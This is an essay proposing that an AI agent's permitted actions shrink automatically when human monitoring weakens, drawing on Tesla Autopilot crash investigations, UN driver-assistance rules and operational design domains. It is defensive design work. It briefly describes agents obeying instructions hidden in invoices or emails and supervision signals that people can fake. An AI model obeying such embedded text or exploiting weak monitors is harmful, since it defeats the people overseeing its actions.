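# Matching an AI agent's permitted actions to the strength of its human monitoring

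## What it means to tie an agent's permissions to its supervision

A company may allow software to pay its suppliers' invoices during office hours, while a clerk checks each payment, but only to draft payments overnight, after the clerk has gone home. The software reads invoices equally well at both times. The company restricts it overnight because nobody would notice a payment to the wrong account until the money had left. Many organisations already do something like this by habit. The proposal examined here would turn the habit into a written rule that software enforces.

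The software in the example is an AI agent. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the term has no generally agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Below, "agent" means a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools.

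A language model on its own only produces text. To change anything outside the conversation, it writes a request in a fixed format that names an operation, such as creating a payment, and gives the values the operation needs, such as payee, amount and account. The program around the model passes this request, known as a tool call, to the accounting system, which carries it out and returns a result. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that the fixed format lets the receiving service check who is calling, reject a malformed request and keep a record. But a well-formed call can still pay the wrong supplier, and somebody has to notice. Some agents instead work a screen with mouse and keyboard. Automatic checks are harder to write for these agents because what a click does depends on which window is in front.

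At an approval prompt, the agent pauses and asks a person to allow or refuse an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks before every action by default, but users can turn the prompts off. Other products ask less often. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without asking, needs one approval per session to edit them, and can treat an approved system command as approved for the rest of the project. A single approval may therefore cover one change or months of changes.

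### What an agent can affect and how far it goes alone

The company in the example could restrain its agent by narrowing its action scope, or it could leave the scope unchanged and reduce the agent's autonomy. Action scope is the set of actions the agent may take, with limits on the places, data, amounts and times involved. Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without a person's involvement. Both are distinct from the agent's skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a decision that developers make, since even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each step.

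They sort autonomy by the role left to the user, and illustrate the roles with an agent that helps to research and write a report:

- As an *operator*, the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request, for instance by suggesting search terms.
- As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over any part of its work.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives direction and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the research. The user can pause the agent or ask for changes, but may have no means of taking over directly.
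- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on something consequential.
- As an *observer*, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Scope and autonomy vary independently. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums with no one watching. It has a great deal of autonomy and almost no scope. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) gives the opposite case from public administration, an agent that can update official records and send formal notifications but performs each step only when an official triggers it. That agent can do lasting damage even though it has almost no autonomy.

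Not every combination of autonomy and scope is sensible, even though a designer can set them separately. Safin and Balta argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people get to correct its errors, so its scope should shrink to what the model handles reliably alone. They sketch this trade-off as a set of curves but state that they assume no formal relationship behind them. They don't specify how much to narrow the scope, or what to do on a day when the supervising official is distracted.

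The five roles leave that open too, because a role describes the person's place in the work more than how well they monitor the agent. The clearest example is the observer role, which covers very different safeguards. Feng and colleagues give the observer a log and an off-switch. Safin and Balta, who adapt the same scale, let the observer monitor and intervene. In IMDA's version, the observer might only audit the agent's actions after the fact.

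### Approving, watching and reviewing

Three kinds of supervision matter for an agent: approval before each action, monitoring with the power to interrupt, and review afterwards. The usual terms, which place people "in" or "on" the loop, spread through military, aviation and vehicle research. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues, with some justification, that they tell readers little about who controls what. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace these terms with a causal test. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce its output without them, and a switch if the process runs to completion by default but they can stop or change it.

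Human supervision can work as a gate, where a clerk must confirm every payment, or as a switch, where the clerk watches payments go through and can halt them. Older scales of automation list these as neighbouring steps (the computer acts if the human approves; the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time), but Baum and Laux object that this obscures a difference in kind. If the clerk falls asleep, payments stop under the first arrangement and continue under the second.

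Review afterwards means reading the log the next morning or the next month. The reviewer can correct the agent's settings and sometimes recover the money, but cannot prevent the payment. Review differs from live supervision in whether the payment can still be stopped, not in how much time has passed. If the bank holds a night's payments until a clerk has checked the batch, the clerk can still stop each of them, so Baum and Laux class such delayed checks with live supervision.

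According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval is the strongest and slowest kind of supervision but turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, watching relies on vigilance that fades, and review catches harm to an individual late. *Data Governance* also calls approving each action on a long task impossible by construction, which is too strong as a description of current practice, since plenty of people do it, at least for a while. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. As users gained experience, they also interrupted more often, from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people starting as approvers and becoming watchers.

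That reading is plausible and somewhat reassuring about experienced users, but it does not establish that the monitoring works. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The figure that matters for safety is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that supervision stops before the harm is done, and it cannot be inferred from how often people interrupt.

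Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee effective supervision either. A clerk who clicks "approve" without reading catches nothing, even though no payment can leave without the click. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight", as a legal requirement, for people who are prepared and able to intervene effectively. More human involvement can even make results worse. Feng and colleagues note that when the material is too complex for users to follow, they may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. To know how well it is supervising an agent, a company therefore has to measure how effective the supervision is rather than count the people involved.

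Baum and Laux describe a fourth form of human control, anticipatory control, in which people set an agent's limits before it runs and revise them based on what it does. The proposal uses anticipatory control to make up for weakness in the other three forms.

### The proposal

Under this proposal, an agent may take an action only if its current supervision, at its measured strength, would stop harmful instances of that action in time and often enough. A written rule sets the minimum success rate for each kind of action. Software outside the model enforces the rule and automatically narrows the agent's permissions when supervision weakens.

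Monitoring strength, in this sense, has two parts: how reliably supervision catches a harmful action and how quickly it stops one. Write *m* for monitoring strength and *A*(*m*) for the action scope that goes with it. If *m′* is weaker than *m*, meaning worse on one part and no better on the other, the rule requires that

*A*(*m′*) ⊆ *A*(*m*).

An agent may do everything under strong supervision that it may do under weak supervision, and possibly more. The formula can still permit an agent to act while no one is watching. In the example, the company's clerk reads everything the agent did overnight the next morning. The agent may write drafts overnight because the clerk can still catch a bad one in the morning, but it may not make payments because by then it would be too late to catch a bad one.

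Nearly everyone who writes about agents accepts the looser idea that oversight should be proportionate to risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, calibrated to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and that approval requirements relax as agents prove reliable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) derives a stricter version from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight: the level of oversight should match the risk of each action before the agent carries it out. It adds that no existing enforcement software does this while an agent is running.

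Proportionate oversight and a binding link both weigh an action's risk against its oversight, but they differ in which one must change when the two don't match. Under proportionate oversight, the risk of an action determines how much oversight the organisation must provide. If the organisation doesn't provide it, it has fallen short, but the agent may well keep paying invoices. Under a binding link, the oversight actually present determines what the agent can do, so the payment tool stops accepting calls if the supervising clerk leaves.

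IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, an automation company, applied the principle to its internal IT requests. Dayos scored the requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer and with an audit every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix for an engineer to approve. It does not handle the riskiest 10%, which include security changes. The scoring includes the feasibility of oversight, but the tiers depend on the type of ticket, so an engineer who has stopped reading the proposed fixes can still approve them.

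Other proposals come closer to a binding link. IMDA also advises denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable, so permissions depend only on whether supervision is present or absent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) introduces an authorization profile for each deployed agent, meant to link a company's delegation policy to system design and oversight in an enforceable form. Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation", in which an agent's scope would expand only with evidence of bounded authority, failure detection, safe recovery and calibrated human control, though they offer this as a heuristic and not as a certified score.

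An agent that loses its permissions whenever the person monitoring it takes a break may not be worth having. How much this matters depends on how many of its mistakes must be caught quickly. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls from its customers' software, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, which suggests that tying permissions to supervision could leave most agent work unaffected. However, Claude made those classifications, and almost half the calls came from software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo. An agent that moves money will be restricted far more often.

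### What driving and aviation supply

Three bodies of knowledge give the proposal its methods.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which an automated system should work. For a car, these are certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed defining ODDs for general-purpose AI too, arguing that a system with no defined limits of use has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk.

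Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the car industry's term for the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is inadequate for the situation, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways. It deals with the sort of hazard that arises when an agent pays a forged invoice that looks genuine, even though the agent may contain no fault that a programmer could fix.

Mode confusion is a supervisor's false belief about which mode an automated system is in, or what that mode does. An agent whose permissions change with its supervision has modes by design, so the proposal creates this hazard. For example, a clerk who believes the agent is only drafting will not watch for payments.

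Driving and aviation met the problem first because they gave machines continuous control early while keeping a person responsible for stepping in. An autopilot that can run for hours leaves the pilot little to do except watch, and a lapse in attention can kill people within seconds. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the machine takes over the practice that keeps its overseer competent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents are repeating this pattern, and that more autonomy leaves users less able to oversee them. The argument about agents still rests largely on analogy, and the paper calls for empirical research on how much users' ability to oversee declines in different kinds of use.

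The analogy is weakest in how boundaries are set. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes that even driving is too open for anyone to list every situation. The ODD sets limits that the environment does not, but a road still has edges, and a sensor can detect rain. An agent instead works in software and language. With a web browser, it can reach almost anything a person at a keyboard can, and the model may treat a sentence hidden in an invoice as an instruction.

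*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) points out that any piece of software has an operational design domain by virtue of its design, namely the conditions in which it meets its requirements. But the company with the invoices has no list of those conditions, so someone has to declare a boundary. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testing could then sample from the declared space, which is impossible to list in full. The declaration also has to take a form that software can enforce. Zhu and Cai note that an instruction like "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket.

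An agent is in one respect easier to stop safely than a car, because a payment system can block a tool call before any money moves. When a car leaves its design domain at speed, a person or system still has to bring it safely to a halt.

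## Choosing between advice and an enforced limit: the record of driver assistance

The company with the invoice agent can keep it from paying suppliers at night by telling staff to switch payments off before they go home, or by making the payment tool refuse calls outside office hours. Car makers faced the same choice when they began selling cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. Tesla mostly advised its drivers where to use the system, and American investigators have since reviewed the results crash by crash. The United Nations vehicle rules, which many other countries apply, rely much more on enforcement.

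### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly, even while the car steers, accelerates and brakes. From level 3, the car monitors the road. A level 3 car can still signal the driver to take over, but level 4 and 5 cars must operate without the driver's help (at level 4, only within stated conditions).

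The driver must also judge whether the car is inside its operational design domain at levels 1 and 2, while the car may do this at levels 3 and 4 (Cho, 2020, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, MIT thesis). Cho studied recent accidents and research on human cognition and found three ways a driver can misjudge this. The driver may have no means of observing a condition that matters, may fail to notice it, or may not know that it matters. A warning in the owner's manual can help only with the last of these.

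### The Williston crash

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system that combines distance-keeping cruise control with automatic steering inside the lane. On 7 May 2016, a Model S was driving on Autopilot at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the road. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate. Its report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) divides Tesla's restrictions on Autopilot into hard constraints, which the car enforced, and soft constraints, which were cautions on the screen and in the manual. The restriction on roads was soft. The manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps. US-27A, where the crash killed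 the driver, has a median but also has junctions where traffic crosses. Autopilot still worked there, as it had on an undivided road earlier in the trip.

Tesla did enforce attention to a limited extent. The car measured twisting force on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was engaged. Above 45 mph, it showed a first warning after one to five minutes without that force. At lower speeds, it gave no warning except on sharp enough curves. If the driver kept ignoring the warnings, the car sounded a chime, then a louder one, then showed a final message, and then stopped in its lane. Drivers could reset the sequence as often as they liked by touching the wheel.

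On the last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of 41 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. It showed seven visual warnings. Six progressed to the first chime and none to the second, so the driver was responding just enough to keep the system running. The longest stretch with no hands detected was nearly six minutes. His last input was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that he could have seen the truck early enough to act. Autopilot never detected the truck, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise crossing traffic.

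The investigators attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. They said Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage for long periods and use the system against Tesla's guidance. They recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, had already supported restricting where the systems can be used. In comments that the NTSB quotes, it wrote that automation "should self-enforce" its design domain rather than leave this to users.

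Christopher Hart, a member of the board, added a statement on why advice fails. He wrote that very few owners read the manual and that people who borrow a car are even less likely to. Those who do read it may forget it or experiment to find the car's limits. He also found the manual's wording ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway.

A lockout has to exclude what the system can't handle, which in this case was traffic crossing the road. Tesla's existing road classification would not have done that. The software treated the undivided road as "non-preferred" and held the car to 5 mph above the speed limit there, but it treated US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph. If Tesla had restricted Autopilot to preferred roads, the system would still have been available where the driver died.

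### Tighter warnings, and the 2023 recall

In September 2016, Tesla revised the software so that warnings came sooner and their timing depended partly on the type of road. After three warnings, automatic steering became unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings, so Tesla enforced attention more strictly but still only advised drivers on where to use the system.

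The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator for car safety, closed its first investigation in January 2017. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) describes the suspected problem as emergency braking or Autopilot that "may not function as designed". Emergency braking systems of the time were not built to respond to crossing traffic, and the regulator found no defect. This finding left open the SOTIF question of whether the system was adequate for the road it was on.

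A later investigation looked at the driver as well as the machine and reached a very different result. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In many of them, another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear or Autopilot was off. But in 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal. For 109 of the 211, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was at least ten. In the 135 incidents with data on how drivers reacted, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

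One of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, was almost a repeat of the Williston crash. A Tesla travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic struck the side of a turning truck.

The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's engagement checks. NHTSA called the company an "industry outlier" because it paired a weak driver engagement system with permissive operating capabilities. That reasoning is close to the case for a binding link between the strength of monitoring and the actions a system is permitted to take. The same weak check would have mattered less in a car that allowed automatic steering only in slow motorway queues.

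Some other Autopilot features probably made supervision worse. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched automatic steering off, while competing systems paused and resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests the driver is not in control.

Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 under the heading "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025), it covered 2,031,220 vehicles, and Tesla had remedied 2,002,587 of them by July 2025. That is almost 99% of the cars, but the figure doesn't show whether their drivers became more attentive. Within months of the recall, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, announced an inquiry into whether the remedy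 worked. The inquiry followed 20 crashes, according to the Bloomberg Tax headline *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months*. That count does not show that the recall failed, because nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without it.

The whole Autopilot record has the same weakness, because crash files include the drivers whom the warnings failed to bring back and leave out those who looked up in time. They also leave out many crashes, since Tesla receives data automatically mostly when an airbag or similar device fires, and NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. So the files can't be used to measure how much a given warning or lockout reduces risk. They do show that stricter timing did not make up for a sensor that could not detect whether drivers were looking. After Tesla shortened its warning intervals and added a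 lockout in 2016, drivers who passed the checks still hit things they had ample time to see.

### Rules that tie the car's permissions to its driver

Countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations approve a type of car before it goes on sale, so a regulator can require a restriction before any crashes happen. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers two relevant regulations, one for cars that monitor the road themselves and one for cars that need a driver to monitor it.

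UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car takes over the driving task. A driver can activate such a system only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned, a physical barrier separates the two directions and traffic cannot cut across, so it could not have been on at Williston. The original version, in force from January 2021, also capped the speed at 60 km/h, which in practice limited the system to motorway congestion. Since January 2023, the regulation has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes. A later supplement limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, an online tracker of vehicle rules, lists the supplement as adopted.

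The driver of such a car may stop watching but must remain available, and the car must check that they are. When the car meets roadworks or bad weather that it cannot manage, it issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) and shuts off whatever the driver was viewing on the built-in screen. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, a procedure such as stopping that minimises danger to its occupants and other traffic.

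Regulation 157 therefore allows weak human monitoring, but only on a narrow set of roads. This restriction also reflects the car's abilities, since the system must handle every situation by itself, including its own failures.

Level 2 systems come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). They may work on many more kinds of road, and the car has to keep checking that the driver is paying attention. It must monitor both hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, the original text sets these deadlines, counted from the moment the driver's hands leave the wheel or eyes leave the road:

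| Response | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 seconds (10 if the eyes are on the road) | 5 seconds |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 15 seconds (20) | 8 seconds |
| Instruction to take control immediately | none | 13 seconds |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 25 seconds (30) | 18 seconds |

The driver at Williston went nearly six minutes without the car detecting his hands on the wheel. Under these rules, his car would have begun stopping within half a minute. If a driver lets the car reach that last stage more than once, the system must stay off until the engine is restarted.

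Two provisions come closer to a binding link than anything Tesla had in 2016. The system may switch on only if it can monitor the driver for disengagement. If it temporarily cannot tell where the driver is looking, it may continue along its lane but must not leave it, so the car keeps its safer permissions and loses the riskier ones when its supervision becomes uncertain. The system also may not begin a manoeuvre such as a lane change while it is warning the driver to pay attention.

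Regulation 171 is less strict about location than it may appear. The car must "aim to detect" the limits of its design and go into standby when it finds that it has crossed one. It will have no way of detecting some limits, and the manufacturer must list these and persuade the approval authority that the car is safe regardless.

The monitoring requirement also has a gap. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that such systems cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally focused on driving. The systems can count a glance back at the road as renewed attention after as little as 200 milliseconds, though manufacturers must have some response to drivers who keep looking away.

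Since 2024 the rules have loosened quickly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises a first set of amendments that lets some cars start manoeuvres themselves and stop asking drivers to hold the wheel. A United Nations (2025) notice made these amendments binding from 26 September 2025. The UN's vehicle committee adopted a second set in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Under the second set, cars may overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it everywhere else, including in cities, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group. The main safeguard left for hands-off driving is the check that the driver is looking ahead, and ETSC objects that looking at the road doesn't prove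 readiness to act.

Some governments had similar worries. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) reproduces the minutes of the UN working party, in which China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each round added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies, which does not really answer the question. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought the hands-off provisions might bring assistance too close to automated driving. In May the working party put another proposal forward for a vote in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), cars could then go without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads as well.

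### Is enforcement worth its costs?

Advice works only if the driver reads the limit, remembers it, notices on the road that the car has crossed it, and then gives up a convenience that still seems to be working. An enforced limit needs only the software to detect that the car has crossed it. An outsider can also test an enforced limit, whereas nobody can test whether two million owners will follow a manual. The NTSB asked the regulator to develop a method for testing enforced limits.

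That argument is strongest for limits on where the system can be used, because the software can often detect whether the car is in a permitted area. Limits that depend on the driver's attention are harder to defend, because the software has to infer attention, which it can't observe, and it will sometimes classify an attentive driver as inattentive or an inattentive driver as attentive.

Driver monitors can raise false alarms. If a monitor checked a driver every ten seconds and wrongly flagged an attentive one 0.5% of the time (both numbers are invented), its 360 checks an hour would produce nearly two false warnings for a driver who never looked away. People who get many false warnings may learn to dismiss them or turn the system off. Regulation 171 makes some allowance for this by letting a car delay its hands-on request while the driver's eyes are on the road.

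Mistakes in the other direction let people defeat the sensor. The Williston car registered the weight of a resting hand as engagement, so a weight hung on one side of the wheel might have worked too. A camera is harder to fool than a torque sensor. But the driver at Williston didn't need a device. He touched the wheel when asked, and any signal that a person can produce without paying attention will eventually become a habit.

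Enforcement also prevents some legitimate use of the system. A car limited to 60 km/h on motorways is of little help on most journeys, and the UN more than doubled the general limit after only two years. It may have had good technical reasons, but a restriction that makes a product much less useful will come under pressure. China's unanswered question suggests that this pressure can build before there is enough evidence to justify relaxing the limit.

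False confidence is harder to assess. UNECE warns that the better an assistance system is, the more its driver will trust it and the less closely they will supervise. A lockout could add to this, because if automated steering is blocked on unsuitable roads, a driver may conclude that any road where it works is safe. At Williston, that conclusion would have been wrong even with a lockout based on Tesla's own road categories. This is a reason to tell people what an enforced limit does not cover, but I see little reason to go back to advice alone.

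Finally, what a car does when it withdraws its help can itself be dangerous. Hart worried about designs that stop the car in a traffic lane on a fast road, because drivers behind get no warning. He asked whether a system with no "graceful exit" should be in use at all. Regulation 171 partly addresses this objection. It requires cars that can change lanes with the driver's confirmation to also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane, where it is safe, during an emergency stop on a highway.

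On balance, the record supports enforcing limits on where driver assistance can be used, wherever software can detect those limits. It also supports checking drivers' attention, but is much less clear about which check works or how strict it should be.

### Which lessons apply to agents

The invoice company should expect a written instruction to fail much as Tesla's manual did. A new clerk won't have read it, and an experienced one may leave payments enabled overnight because nothing went wrong last time. There is little reason to expect clerks to be more attentive than drivers, who neglected to watch even when their lives depended on it, since a clerk risks far less by looking away from a payment queue.

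The company would also repeat Tesla's mistake with steering-wheel sensors if its software treated a click on an approval prompt, an open window or a recent keystroke as proof of supervision. None of these signals measures whether the clerk would catch a bad payment, which is what the company needs to know.

Regulation 171 offers a useful model for handling a lost monitoring signal. A car that can no longer detect its driver's gaze stays in its lane, and an agent that can no longer tell whether its clerk is monitoring it could likewise keep drafting payments without sending them. The company could also copy the requirement to list the limits that the software can't detect. That list would include "Pay only genuine invoices", since a tool can check an amount or an account number but may not be able to recognise a good forgery.

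The time limits used in cars do not carry over to AI agents. Five seconds makes sense on a road because a car at 74 mph covers about 165 metres in that time. A payment may become final almost at once or sit in a bank's queue until morning, so the company has to base its deadlines on how long each action remains reversible. It can also enforce its limits more readily than a carmaker can, since blocking a payment does not strand a driver in traffic. Exceptions include an agent that stops halfway through a set of linked changes, which needs its own way to stop safely.

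Drivers can also see the road for themselves, while people supervising AI agents often see only what the agent shows them. A driver can spot a truck through the windscreen whether or not the car has detected it. A clerk may see only the agent's summary of an invoice, and if the agent has misread the account number, the summary will probably repeat the error. Even a fully attentive clerk would need the original invoice and the supplier's records to catch it, and a camera that tracks the clerk's eyes could not show whether the company had provided those documents.

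## Writing down where the agent may act and what it may do

Whoever sets an agent's limits has to write them in terms that software can check, and an instruction like "Pay routine invoices during the day" is too vague for that. Car engineers have worked on this problem for years. Their way of writing limits down makes sense for agents too, although few of the specific limits do.

### How engineers specify a driving domain

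The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) into three groups. Scenery elements are fixed things such as lanes, junctions and bridges. Environmental conditions include weather, light and the car's data connection. Dynamic elements are the moving things, namely other traffic and the car itself.

Each group divides into finer attributes, and whoever writes the domain decides how detailed to be. A broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so a domain that permits rain also permits downpours. If the car can handle only light rain, the domain has to specify rainfall of less than 2.5 mm an hour. One limit can also depend on another. In ISO's example, a car may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

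The author must also decide whether the agent may act in conditions that the document doesn't mention. ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers and their suppliers, publishes OpenODD, a standard for writing domains in machine-readable form. In an earlier concept paper, ASAM distinguishes a restrictive definition, which excludes whatever it does not list, from a permissive one, which includes it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) notes that authors can choose between the two for the whole domain or for single attributes.

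A good template can prevent careless omissions. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) expresses the ISO attributes in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. Its template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and uses 2.7 if none is given. It has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so whoever fills it in has to state it. A company could likewise provide no default for the largest payment an agent may make.

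A car detects that it is leaving its domain by comparing the conditions around it with those written down for the domain. ISO calls for the car to detect an approaching boundary early enough to ask the driver to take over, bring itself to a safe state or continue in a reduced mode.

ISO leaves the role of the human driver out of the ODD. Khlaaf extended the idea to AI systems in general and included users as a category. A binding link between the agent's permissions and its monitoring requires Khlaaf's version, because the clerk's monitoring is one of the conditions under which the agent may make payments.

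### Splitting the domain into micro-ODDs

A single set of limits has to suit the worst conditions in the domain, so a following distance that is safe on an icy slope is needlessly long on a dry, flat road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) therefore proposes dividing the domain into many micro-ODDs, regions within which the relevant values stay inside known bounds. Engineers work out the worst-case following distance for each region and can test it on a real road. The car switches regions as its estimate of the conditions changes. Together, the regions must cover every possible state, so the scheme includes a defensive region for any state the others leave out. In that region, the car will usually stop.

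Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply micro-ODDs to safety guards. They do not think anyone can yet give strong assurances about an AI component itself, so they surround it with simpler systems that can overrule it. A single guard for all conditions may intervene too often and too crudely, for instance by braking hard at a false alarm, so they suggest several guards, each built for one micro-ODD. Radar with emergency braking may suit dense traffic, while on a motorway it would be better to look further ahead with cameras and adjust the speed.

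A detector has to recognise the current micro-ODD and select the matching guard, and if it makes a mistake, the wrong guard applies. Bloomfield and Rushby think the task may be simple enough to do without AI. It should be simpler still for an agent that calls tools, because the software has the exact operation, values and time of each request. Drafting a payment and releasing one can therefore have separate limits. At eight in the evening, for example, the invoice agent can be inside its domain for drafting but outside it for releasing.

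### From roads to accounts

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, wrote an ODD for software agents that defend computer networks. They define it as a set of permitted combinations:

ODD ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

Here *A* is the set of assets the agent may touch, *T* the time windows, *D* the levels of data sensitivity and *P* the possible responses. Each permission applies to a specific combination of these four. In the paper's worked example, the agent may isolate a test machine without approval but needs two people's approval to isolate one that serves customers. If the agent's information about planned maintenance is missing or out of date, it goes back to proposing actions for a person to approve.

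One of their scenarios shows why that last rule matters. An agent sees files being renamed in bulk, mistakes this for ransomware and cuts off a server that customers depend on. The renaming was an approved migration that nobody had entered in the domain. Kang and colleagues show how to write a domain for an agent, but they worked through such cases on paper and did not measure how much harm a domain prevents in a deployed system.

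An agent that pays invoices needs a somewhat different list. The agent's scenery is the systems and accounts it can reach and the kinds of data they hold. It can reach one mailbox, the register of suppliers, the purchase orders and one bank account, but it cannot open payroll records. These limits are the firmest available because the company can enforce them by never giving the agent passwords to other systems and accounts.

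Time-of-day limits can be applied to an agent almost exactly as they are to driving. Limits on amounts and rates need more care than speed limits do, because a car makes one journey at a time, while an agent can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times in a morning. The company therefore has to limit the total amount paid as well as the size of each payment.

The other parties in the agent's domain are the recipients of its payments and the people whose text it reads. The model may obey a sentence in a stranger's email, so the domain's description should specify that only the company's written settings and the clerk's requests count as instructions. Software can record where text came from, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore commands in it, so the limits on payments have to hold even when the model obeys the wrong person.

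Finally, the domain should name the languages and task types the company has tested the agent on. If the tests covered English and German, a Polish invoice is outside the domain even if the agent seems to read it well. Software can detect a document's language fairly easily, but it will have more trouble recognizing a credit note that looks like an invoice.

A domain can also exclude things that the agent does well. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor, but the hospital's rules forbid it from doing so at certain hours. The ban on paying invoices overnight is the same kind of limit.

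### Sorting actions by the harm they can do

The company also needs to know which actions call for close supervision. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) divides an agent's operations into read-only, reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. A compensatable action cannot be undone, but a later action can make up for it, as a refund makes up for an overcharge. Kang and colleagues sensibly treat an action as reversible only if the reversal finishes within a set time, and they suspend the agent's authority when a rehearsal of the reversal fails.

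If the company classified actions only by whether they can be reversed, it would misclassify the invoice agent's most dangerous action, changing a supplier's account number. If the agent enters a fraudster's number, the clerk can restore the old one in seconds, but any payments made in the meantime have gone to the fraudster. The company should therefore also record how long an action takes to cause harm, whether it affects anyone outside the company, and the largest loss a single instance could cause. The time until harm matters because it is how long the clerk has to catch a mistake. Effects outside the company matter because the company cannot order a stranger to return money.

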